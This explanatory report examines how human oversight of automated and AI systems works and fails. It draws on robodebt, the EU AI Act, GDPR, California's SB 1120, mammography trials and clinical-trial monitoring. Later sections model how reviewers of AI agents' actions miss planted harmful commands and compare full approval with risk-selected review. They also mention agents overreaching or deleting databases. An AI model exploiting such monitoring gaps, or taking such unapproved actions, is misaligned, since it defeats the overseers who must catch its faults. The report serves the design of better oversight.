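Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows what can happen when findings from single cases don't reach the people in charge of the system. The scheme, which used a simple calculation rather than AI, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread their yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while she was on benefits. The government could then demand money that she didn't owe. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the method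 was inaccurate.

People could appeal to a tribunal, which noticed the fault, but officials ignored the warnings for years. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases, going back to 2016, the tribunal wasn't satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. It accepted averaging in another 114.

According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that her 400 staff couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. A count of rejected debts, sorted by the reason for rejection, could have exposed the fault without staff having to read every decision. The robodebt scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

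### When each layer relies on another

Adding layers of oversight can also make each overseer less careful. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of "diffusion of responsibility" between two overseers in their hiring case, meaning each might leave a problem to the other. In the case description, the technician and the compliance officer can both stop the scoring, but neither has to. The manager may assume that the dashboard will reveal any bias, and the technician may take a lack of reports from managers as a good sign.

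Psychologists have studied a related effect, social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task when they share it. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that they believed a robot had already inspected. The robot's marks were correct until the last quarter of the task, when it missed five defects. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of these on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone, so they missed about twice as many. Both groups looked at nearly the whole surface of each board, so a supervisor who measured only that wouldn't have noticed the difference.

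It also matters whether the second person sees the first person's result. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested pairs on a visual search task modelled on mammography. She found no sign of loafing when the second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks. Second inspectors who could see the marks spent less time searching, though these pairs still found more targets than people working alone. Cymek also describes an earlier experiment in a simulated chemical plant, in which two people working at the same time checked no more of the automation's decisions between them than one person did.

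Inspectors in these experiments repeated the same task, whereas oversight layers do different tasks, so the effect may be weaker between layers. The results still suggest some caution about sharing information. A technician can safely warn managers that transcripts of accented speech are unreliable, because it helps them know where to look. But managers should record their own judgement of a particular applicant before she shares hers.

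An organisation can also test its layers of oversight by planting faults. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to improve detection of real ones. An employer could submit the same interview twice, once with degraded sound, and see which layer detects the problem and how quickly.

### Reasons that don't depend on catching errors

So far, this report has assumed that the person overseeing a system is there to reduce harm. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles that lawmakers may want a person to play, and most of them don't require catching errors.

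| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | A doctor adjusts a risk score because her patient refuses blood transfusions |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | A pilot takes over from a faulty autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | An official explains a refusal of parole |
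| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | A judge hears a defendant before sentencing |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A physician takes responsibility for a treatment |
| Stand-in | Show that the organisation has done something | A clerk signs off results she can't change |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each automated trade |
| Warm body | Keep a job | A driver stays in an automated truck |
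| Interface | Help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details |

One person may fill several of these roles, and some roles are less respectable than others. A "warm body" protects the worker rather than the people the system affects, and a stand-in may protect nobody. Apart from accuracy, the serious reasons for involving a person in each case are dignity, the right to a hearing, accountability and legitimacy.

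Crootof and colleagues distinguish two arguments from dignity. On the strong version, a machine that makes an important decision about someone treats her as a mere bundle of data, while a human decision-maker shows respect just by being human. On the weaker version, the human decision-maker matters because of what she does, such as considering unusual circumstances or letting the person affected object. The strong version implies that even a clerk who approves everything unread shows respect, though it is hard to see how. The weaker version avoids this problem, but it also allows for other arrangements that do the same things.

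A case from Michigan shows the value of a hearing. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them didn't check. If they didn't respond, MIDAS began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Among the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Even someone whom MIDAS accused correctly could complain that nobody had listened to her before it took her wages.

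An essay in Jotwell, an online law journal, argues that courts and agencies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what it is like to go to prison or lose benefits. Citing the US Supreme Court's decision in *Morgan v. United States*, it adds that whoever hears the case must also decide it. An official who only collects statements for a machine to weigh would not meet this standard.

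Accountability requires someone who can bear blame. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that humans can be morally responsible and machines can't, so human involvement preserves the chain of responsibility. But an overseer who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent a failure may serve only to absorb liability. The researcher M.C. Elish calls her a "moral crumple zone" if the blame she absorbs protects the system and its makers. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The helmsmen hadn't realised which station controlled the steering, because the notice on the screen was too small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

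Legitimacy depends partly on reasons. Someone who loses her job or is refused parole needs to know why before she can accept the decision or contest it. Crootof and colleagues point out that whoever gives the reasons needs to understand how the system reached its result, but doesn't need the power to change it. They also cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though the source of the data mattered far more. That study measured only how legitimate decisions seem to people. A friendly official who invents a plausible reason might make a decision seem more legitimate without making it so.

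### Do these reasons defeat the match?

*Metis AI* (2026) argues that where a decision's legitimacy depends on human judgement, a person cannot add accountability by reviewing what a machine has already decided. She has to do the task herself, with AI as support. Baum and Laux would call her role constitutive rather than corrective, because there is no decision without her. If this is right about criminal sentencing, no machine should pass sentence, so there is no need to choose between a veto, an audit and a sample for overseeing one. A judge would have to decide every case, even if she made more mistakes than a machine would.

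The other answer is that these reasons add a duty without changing which form of oversight suits which harm. A careful hearing doesn't make an unfair pattern easier to see, so someone still has to compare a judge's sentences by race to catch it. The reasons also vary with the decision. Crootof and colleagues note that a missile has no claim to have a human decide whether to shoot it down, and that predicting sewer repairs hardly affects anyone's dignity. They want lawmakers to specify which role a person should play, because different roles need different powers. This resembles matching oversight to harm, but also takes the purpose of the review into account.

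The second answer is more convincing for most systems. Even where the first is right and the decision shouldn't be left to a machine, the other forms of oversight are still needed, because the judge's decisions have to be audited. However, the added duty to hold hearings takes up the time of skilled people who could otherwise be looking for faults, and an organisation that counts every hearing as a safety check will overestimate how many faults it catches.

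One way to tell whether the duty applies is to ask if someone could reasonably object to a machine's decision even if it was correct. A defendant facing prison could, but a diabetic whose pump gives the right dose hardly could. Hiring is harder to judge. A rejected applicant has a good claim to know the reason, whatever right to human review the law gives her, but employers have long turned people down after a quick look at a CV. If a human recruiter doesn't owe every applicant a hearing, it isn't obvious that an employer owes one just because it uses a machine. Offering hearings on request would respect applicants' interest in being heard and leave the manager more time to watch the videos with garbled transcripts.

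## Do current laws require the same oversight everywhere?

A uniform mandate is a law that requires the same form of human review whatever harm a system can cause. Critics sometimes read the EU's AI Act as one. Article 14 requires human oversight of every "high-risk" AI system. Some of these are stand-alone systems in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit, welfare benefits, policing and the courts. Others are parts of products that need safety approval, such as medical devices.

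### What Article 14 asks for

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
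- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities cover most of what Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. The first and third give the overseer knowledge, and the last two give her power. The second, awareness of automation bias, is a weak substitute for the self-control they require. Dissanayake and colleagues warned programmers about hidden faults, and the programmers still missed most of them. The list also omits fitting intentions, which Sterz and colleagues require.

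Article 14 requires that a person be able to step in, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each output or specify how often that person must check. It also requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and overseers need the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The Article requires a specific form of review in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The organisation using the software may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

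A second check helps only if the two people don't make the same mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Two officers who both trust the software that much will confirm many of the same false matches. Cymek's experiments suggest that the second officer shouldn't see the first officer's verdict. "Separately" could mean that, but the text doesn't say so explicitly.

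The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. False matches are especially serious in these fields because they can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

### Duties that work on many cases at once

Other parts of the Act deal with patterns. Article 10 requires data to be examined for biases that could endanger people, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and requires measures against those biases (Springlex, *Article 10 Data and data governance*). Data sets for training, validation and testing must also be "sufficiently representative" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*).

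After launch, providers must systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*. This monitoring is meant to let providers learn from experience and correct faults in time, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*.

So the Act has something like a statistical audit, though not under the heading of human oversight. But Article 10 concerns data sets, and unfairness can also come from how people use a system's advice. Kentucky judges, for example, overrode their tool more often for Black defendants. Article 72 could cover such effects, but it puts the duty on the provider, while the bank or employer holds most of the records.

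The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, makes it easier for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to look for bias themselves. Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which EU law protects as a special category of personal data. The Act had allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose. Deployers, and providers of other AI systems, may now do so too if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as anonymised records, wouldn't work.

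Under the amendment, this permission doesn't create a duty to look for bias. The amendment also forbids other parties from accessing the data and requires that the data be deleted once the bias has been corrected. Read literally, these conditions would make it hard for a bank to give the data to an independent auditor of the kind New York's Local Law 144 requires. They would also force the bank to collect the data again to check that its correction had lasted.

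### How uniform is the mandate?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk system to have people who can understand it, override it and stop it. A provider that audits its system every month must still include an override. But the Article doesn't prescribe the same review for each system. An employer could argue that commensurate oversight of a hiring tool means having someone who compares selection rates every month and can suspend the tool, and letting managers override it when they spot a clear mistake. This would come close to matching the form of oversight to the kind of harm.

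Nobody knows yet whether regulators will accept that argument. Cautious employers may prefer to have a person approve every decision, because a log of approvals is easy to show an inspector, and oversight would then become uniform in practice despite the flexible wording.

The stop button and override in Article 14 of the EU AI Act suit physical machines best, but cars and aircraft fall largely outside the Article. They are covered by their own safety laws, which are to adopt the AI Act's requirements later. Social media feeds and general chatbots aren't high-risk under the AI Act merely because they can show people harmful content, and the Digital Services Act deals with much of that harm on large platforms. Many of the remaining systems decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. Article 14 therefore applies most directly to allocative harm, where overriding individual decisions helps least.

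This isn't true of every system it covers. Medical devices and systems that control critical infrastructure can cause accidents, and a person may have time to prevent some of them.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The amendment delayed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. Members of the European Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026. The amendment leaves the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

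| Date | What the amended Act provides |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where equivalent product law limits the Act's requirements |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on post-market monitoring |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Article 14, apply to stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products; equivalent rules for machinery must apply by this date |
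| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were on the market before the rules applied |

Other systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, including copies sold later. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, employers could still buy the same version in 2030 without Article 14 applying to it. Companies update most software more often than that, but some updates may not count as significant.

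The Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's high-risk rules, including those on human oversight. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that works on workplace safety standards, says the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

For other regulated products, the Commission can limit specific requirements, including those of Article 14, where product law already protects people at least as well. Both changes allow oversight to vary more by product. For example, a rule for robotic arms can specify how fast an arm must stop, which is too specific for a rule that also covers credit scoring. The changes could also weaken oversight if the new requirements are vague, although the amendment requires that the level of protection not fall.

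Technical standards will probably decide what "commensurate" means in practice. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. The European Parliament and Council gave the late arrival of standards as a main reason for the delay, and told the Commission to have standards or other guidance ready in time. ISO/IEC 42105, a global guideline on human oversight for organisations of every type, was in development in 2025, according to *Better Together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), but an international guideline doesn't by itself create the European presumption. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has issued its own advice, *Human oversight guideline*.

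### A right to a human, and a human for one decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A fully automated loan refusal would usually qualify.

There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

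This right is nearly as general as Article 14. It applies to any kind of harm above the threshold, and it always leads to a review of a single case, which does little to address an unfair pattern. Green adds that the right works only after the decision, and only for people who know about it and have the means to use it.

An organisation could also try to exploit the word "solely" by having a clerk approve every output and then claiming that a human decided. European data protection authorities have said that such a token gesture doesn't count. In its 2023 *Schufa* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit agency's automatic score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 then still applies to the score, even if one of the lender's employees handles the final step.

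California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is much more specific. Health insurers may use AI to help review requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

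The California law specifies which decision needs review, who must review it and what evidence the reviewer must consider. It also treats wrong denials more strictly than wrong approvals, since an insurer may let software approve a treatment but not refuse one. If the software would approve 900 of 1,000 requests, physicians have to examine the other 100, where a patient could be wrongly denied care. The insurer bears most of the cost of any wrong approval.

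Having a physician review individual files fits the evidence fairly well, because the physician can find facts that the software overlooked. To address unfair patterns, the law separately prohibits the tool from discriminating and requires insurers to review its performance periodically. The law can't guarantee that the physician reads each file carefully.

### Forty-one policies and an untested assumption

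Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned either criminal-justice risk scores or the Allegheny tool. He sorted them by what they call on people to do.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by machine | 20 | GDPR, Article 22 |
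| Insist on human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions, under which a human makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on how public agencies use facial recognition |

None of the seven documents in the last group defines "meaningful" precisely. Together, they suggest that a reviewer must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm's advice.

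Green's first criticism is that most research shows people can't do these things reliably. They follow wrong advice and reject good advice. Giving them the power to override the advice doesn't solve this, because most officials in high-stakes settings already have it. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more people in detention.

His second criticism, which follows from the first, is that a safeguard that doesn't work makes a bad system easier to adopt if people believe it works. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court acknowledged that the COMPAS risk score was imperfect, but allowed it in sentencing as long as judges used their discretion. The promise of human judgement helped to justify the tool, although nobody had shown that judges could correct its errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and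 the vendor can also blame the official who approved the output.

Green proposes two stages of "institutional oversight" rather than letting algorithms decide alone or barring governments from using them. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that it improves people's decisions and that any planned human oversight works. A human reviewer can't make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy. Second, the public must be able to review the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it has been approved.

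His survey covers documents he found through searches, so the counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the 41 documents concern a few controversial American tools. He also defines human oversight narrowly, as human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision. His criticism therefore applies to the veto, and mostly not to audits or sampling. An agency could use an audit as part of the evidence he asks for.

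People can sometimes oversee algorithms, so it is too strong to claim that they never can. Green himself notes that Allegheny's workers overrode many erroneous scores. In Yan's experiment, people blocked more than half of an assistant's overreach when the prompts were few and readable. These results support the view that oversight fails when it is badly designed, and that overseers do better with independent information, enough time and a task they can understand.

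Corrêa and colleagues give a legal version of this reply. They accept that overseers may rely too much on a system, lack time, or know too little to challenge it, but they argue that the AI Act addresses some of these problems, for example by promoting AI literacy. They add that an extra human safeguard still seems preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view.

The AI literacy example is weaker now than when the paper was written. The Act used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendment, they need only take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still choose overseers with the necessary competence and training.

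Green's second criticism is that human review can do harm, because agencies may adopt worse systems when they count on a person to catch the errors. Calling review an extra safeguard assumes that it is harmless and inexpensive. The reply is still compatible with his proposal, because if well-designed oversight works, an agency should be able to test it with planted errors before launch and publish the result. Testing would take time and money that a small town council may not have, and requiring proof of benefit could delay a tool that would help officials do better than they do unaided. The case for testing first is still strong where a wrong decision can put someone in jail or take away their income.

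### What the AI Act leaves out for fairness

Corrêa and colleagues identify three ways human oversight could make AI fairer. People might correct biased outputs. They can also be held accountable for a decision, which a machine can't, and bring empathy to it. A teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings at home may extend a deadline, while a grading system would apply the same rule to everyone.

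They conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. It mentions fairness just five times in 144 pages, and its binding articles never define the term. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, describes fairness in terms such as equal access, gender equality and avoiding discriminatory effects. This description is little help to an overseer who has to choose between conflicting standards of fairness.

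They also criticise how the Act divides oversight between providers and deployers. The provider has to identify the oversight measures before it sells the system, when it may know little about the people a particular employer or agency will judge. The deployer knows more about them but may not understand the model. Explanations are meant to help, but they can make overseers rely on the system more.

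The Act also has no provisions on how long human oversight should last or on oversight at the level of the organisation. Article 14 describes what individual people must be able to do, but not who compares their decisions or who acts when several of them report the same fault. Accountability is incomplete too, because the Act doesn't directly regulate who is liable for harm.

One duty in the Act does resemble Green's proposal. Under Article 27, public bodies and some companies, such as banks that score borrowers, must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe their human oversight measures and notify the authorities of the results. But they don't have to show that the oversight works or get public approval before they start. A welfare agency could therefore comply by stating that a caseworker reviews every refusal, without checking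 whether the caseworker can tell wrong refusals from right ones.

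## Does uniform review waste reviewers' time?

Review is wasteful if the same hours, used differently, would prevent more harm. By this definition, a caseworker who signs every refusal but can't tell which ones are wrong is wasting her time only if there is a better use for it, even if she catches very few faults. A review that catches many faults can also be wasteful if the hours would prevent more harm elsewhere. Hearings need a different test, because they also serve purposes other than catching faults.

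For reviews of individual cases,

harm prevented per hour = *n* × *b* × *c* × *a* × *h*,

where *n* is the number of cases the reviewer gets through in an hour, *b* is the base rate among them, *c* is her catch rate, *a* is the chance of acting in time once she has caught a fault, and *h* is the average harm a faulty case would do.

Suppose a nurse reads 60 AI-drafted messages to patients an hour, 1% contain a dangerous mistake, and she catches 80% of those. If she reads the messages before they go out, she stops about one dangerous message every two hours. If she reads them a day later, when nine in ten patients have already acted on the advice, *a* falls from 1 to 0.1, and she prevents harm about once every 21 hours.

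The factors also affect each other. Reading faster raises *n* but usually lowers *c*. Choosing suspicious cases raises *b*, but someone has to spend time building and maintaining the selection method. A full account would also subtract the harm that false alarms cause, such as delaying correct advice to a patient.

### Two thousand actions or twenty

Suppose a company's AI agents take 2,000 actions a day, and the company has people approve every one, which the AI Act doesn't require. At 30 seconds per action, this takes 16.7 hours a day, about two people's full working day, and the reviewers catch 14% of the harmful actions.

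The company could instead have software pick out the 20 most suspicious actions and give a reviewer ten minutes for each. This takes 3.3 hours, and she catches 60% of the harmful actions among the 20. If the 20 include a share *s* of the day's harmful actions, she catches 0.60 × *s* of the day's total. Selective review therefore prevents more harm than full review if *s* is above 0.14 / 0.60, or about 23%, and takes a fifth of the time. It prevents more harm per hour if *s* is above about 5%.

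Only the 14% was measured, in the experiment where Anthropic planted dangerous commands among its testers' approval prompts. The other numbers are assumptions, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If the reviewer caught only a third of the harmful actions in her selection, as people who had set their own rules did in Yan's experiment, the selection would have to contain 42% of all harmful actions. If the people asked to approve every action caught only 5% of the harmful ones, like Anthropic's testers late in a session, 8% would be enough.

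A threshold of 23% is quite demanding, because the 20 actions are only 1% of the total. Twenty actions picked at random would contain about 1% of the day's harmful actions, and the reviewer would catch 0.6% of them. Full review would then catch more, even per hour. To reach the threshold, the software has to find harmful actions at 23 times the rate of a random draw. If 10 of the 2,000 actions are harmful, it has to select at least three of them for her to review.

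The threshold also assumes that all harmful actions do equal damage. If one of the ten would delete the customer database and the other nine would each waste an hour of an employee's time, software that found only the deletion would prevent far more harm than a full review that caught one or two of the ten at random.

### One radiologist or two

A Swedish trial tested this kind of selection in breast screening with about 106,000 women. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned each woman either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system decided how many radiologists would read her mammogram.

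Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe a procedure in which an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or lower, and two read each of the 7.2% that scored 10. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings.

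| | Two radiologists for every scan | AI decides between one and two |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The new procedure needed 44% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers. With it, radiologists found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 under the standard procedure. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that the new procedure was at most slightly worse on this measure. By the definition above, reading every scan twice was wasteful once this alternative existed, unless the readings took much longer with the AI.

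The AI was very good at identifying the scans most likely to show cancer. In the trial's interim results, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, radiologists found 72.3 cancers per 1,000 scans with the top score, compared with 6.1 per 1,000 overall. If top-scoring scans made up the same share of all scans in the interim results as in the full trial, they contained about 85% of the cancers that radiologists detected. Under the standard procedure, most second readings go to scans that are very unlikely to show cancer.

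But the extra cancers must have been found largely because of the AI's risk scores and marks. Radiologists saw the score for each scan and, if it was 8 or more, could display marks on suspicious areas. Selection alone can't explain the gain, because most scans got one reading instead of two under the new procedure, and radiologists referred difficult cases to a joint reassessment by two colleagues about equally often in both groups (just under 4% of scans). The trial therefore shows that selection and AI support together beat two readings for every scan, but not how many cancers selection would have missed without the support.

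The radiologists also used their own judgment. Their instructions were to read each scan themselves before displaying the AI's marks, and to call back every woman in the highest-risk 1% or so unless the AI was obviously wrong. They called back only 39% of this group. Hernström and colleagues think false alarms stayed low because the radiologists were willing to dismiss the AI's warnings.

Two differences limit what a company with AI agents can learn from this trial. Biopsies and cancer registries eventually show which scans contained a cancer, so developers can train and test a risk score on many confirmed cases. The company may have only a handful of confirmed accidents, and each new model may fail in new ways. The trial also changed the amount of review more than its form, since a radiologist in both groups read each scan before the woman got her result. It is good evidence for varying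 the number of readings with each case's risk, but it didn't test replacing individual readings with an audit or a random sample.

### Checking clinical trials

Clinical trials have a similar problem with uniform checks. The sponsor sends monitors to the participating hospitals, where they traditionally compare all the reported data with the patients' records. *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency* (Klatte, 2022) cites an estimate that this comparison can take up to a quarter of a trial's budget.

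In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) describe ADAMON, a study that randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 trials to either extensive monitoring or a cheaper, risk-adapted approach. At the extensively monitored sites, monitors checked all of every patient's data. At the risk-adapted sites in intermediate-risk trials, they checked every patient's consent but other key data for only 20% or 50% of patients, depending on whether the site had noticeable problems. In low-risk trials, they visited each risk-adapted site once. Independent auditors, who didn't know how each site had been monitored, later looked for serious violations of the rules that protect patients and data.

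Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours at the sites as risk-adapted monitoring but made no clear difference to the rate of serious violations. Auditors found serious violations for 64% of patients with extensive monitoring and 59% with risk-adapted monitoring, and the difference almost vanished after adjustment for trial and site. At best, extensive monitoring could have lowered the rate by about 8 percentage points.

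A French study, OPTIMON, made a similar comparison across 22 research projects, with 759 participants in the final analysis. Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, which reviewed evidence up to 2021, combined the two studies. It estimated that a serious violation was 1.03 times as likely with risk-based monitoring as with extensive monitoring (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). *Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* found fewer errors in the most important data with risk-based monitoring than with extensive monitoring, but it reports only a correlation.

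The violation rates in ADAMON were so high under both approaches that neither can have prevented much. Brosteanu and colleagues partly blame trial rules that were needlessly complicated or didn't fit how the hospitals worked. So the best alternative use of a reviewer's hour may be to simplify the rule that people keep breaking rather than to review a different case. In an AI system, it may be to remove the agent's permission to delete the database.

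One of ADAMON's results favours extensive monitoring. Hospitals must report serious adverse events, such as a patient's unexpected admission to intensive care. Auditors found 290 events that hospitals had reported late or not at all. Under extensive monitoring, 18% of these had never been reported, compared with 31% under risk-adapted monitoring. These figures are not adjusted for differences between sites, but they make sense. Checking a sample of patients' files can show that a hospital is bad at reporting, but it won't find missing reports for patients outside the sample. ADAMON also left out the riskiest trials, because its risk-adapted plan for them was almost as intensive as the extensive one.

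Saving reviewers' time can also create work for other staff. In one study that Cochrane reviewed, monitors who checked only key data left few errors behind, but data managers had more to do. A company that compares two kinds of review should count everyone's hours, including those of the engineers who maintain the selection software.

### Changing the form as well as the amount

ADAMON and OPTIMON, like the Swedish trial, mostly varied how much people checked. The START study came closer to varying the form of checking. According to Klatte, it covered 4,371 participants at 196 sites. All the sites had statistical checks of the central database and checks by their own staff, and a random selection also had a yearly visit from outside monitors.

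The visits found problems that the other checks had missed. Monitoring revealed serious problems for 6.4% of participants at sites with visits and 3.8% at sites without. But the visits cost about $2 million, or around $36,000 for each additional participant with a detected problem if the two groups were the same size. Cochrane says none of the missed problems seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results. The statistical checks didn't replace the visits, but the money could probably have prevented more harm elsewhere.

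None of the five comparisons in Cochrane's review tested the match directly, because none assigned a form of checking to each type of harm. A direct test could randomly assign similar companies to two groups. In the first group, people would approve every decision. In the second, they would spend the same number of hours reviewing irreversible actions, which they could veto, auditing decisions about people, and checking a sample of written output. Researchers would then plant the same faults in both groups and compare the harm.

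Reviewing every rejection can take many hours and do little to reduce allocative harm. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to an employer each month, and its screening tool selects 24% of the women and 30% of the men for interviews. If the women and men are equally qualified, women lose about 72 interviews a year because of the tool. A recruiter who spends five minutes on each rejection needs 146 hours a year. If she can't tell which rejections result from the bias and overturns one in ten for both women and men, she narrows the gap by about 7 interviews a year.

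An audit with an 80% chance of detecting the gap might take 40 hours. If the employer then removes the cause completely, the audit prevents about 58 lost interviews on average over the following year. That is roughly 1.4 per hour, compared with 0.05 for the recruiter. Most of the audit's benefit comes from later cases, which the formula for individual reviews leaves out.

These numbers are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that the employer could remove the cause completely. The recruiter would also correct plain mistakes that the audit doesn't cover. But the audit is almost 30 times better per hour, so it would still be better if the employer removed only a tenth of the bias. For accidents and content harm, the comparison depends much more on the details, because a person can often recognise those faults in a single case.

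### The case for uniform rules

Selecting cases for review requires predicting where the faults will be, and people are often bad at this. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* looked at 43 medical studies that used ADAMON's approach. Monitors visited the studies labelled high-risk more often, but those studies tended to have fewer problems, probably because regulators watch risky studies more closely and researchers therefore plan them better. Reviewers who relied on the label alone would have spent extra time on the studies that needed it least.

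Warning signs in the data can be a weak guide to where problems are, too. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) compared 42 visits to hospital sites that had set off warnings, for example by having many missing forms, with 42 visits to similar sites that had set off few or none. Monitors found new serious problems on 88% of the visits that followed warnings and 81% of the others. When problems are this common, no way of choosing sites can find them at a much higher rate. The warnings still had some value, because the figures were 86% and 60% when the comparison left out failures to renew patients' consent, which were often about minor changes.

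This objection is a good reason to test a selection method before relying on it, but not to review everything forever. For a few weeks, the company with the agents could score all 2,000 daily actions while people still approve each one. Since its reviewers miss most harmful actions, it should also plant some. It could then check how many of the known harmful actions are among each day's 20 highest scores. If the method picks out only 10% of them, it shouldn't replace full review.

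If a rule demands less review for low-risk systems, companies may also describe their systems as low-risk to avoid review. Even people with no such motive disagree about risk. *Validation of a risk-assessment scale and a risk-adapted monitoring plan* reports that when the developers of OPTIMON's four-level risk scale gave 200 study protocols to 49 assessors, agreement between the assessors was only moderate to good. Such disagreement leaves room for a company to argue for the lower level.

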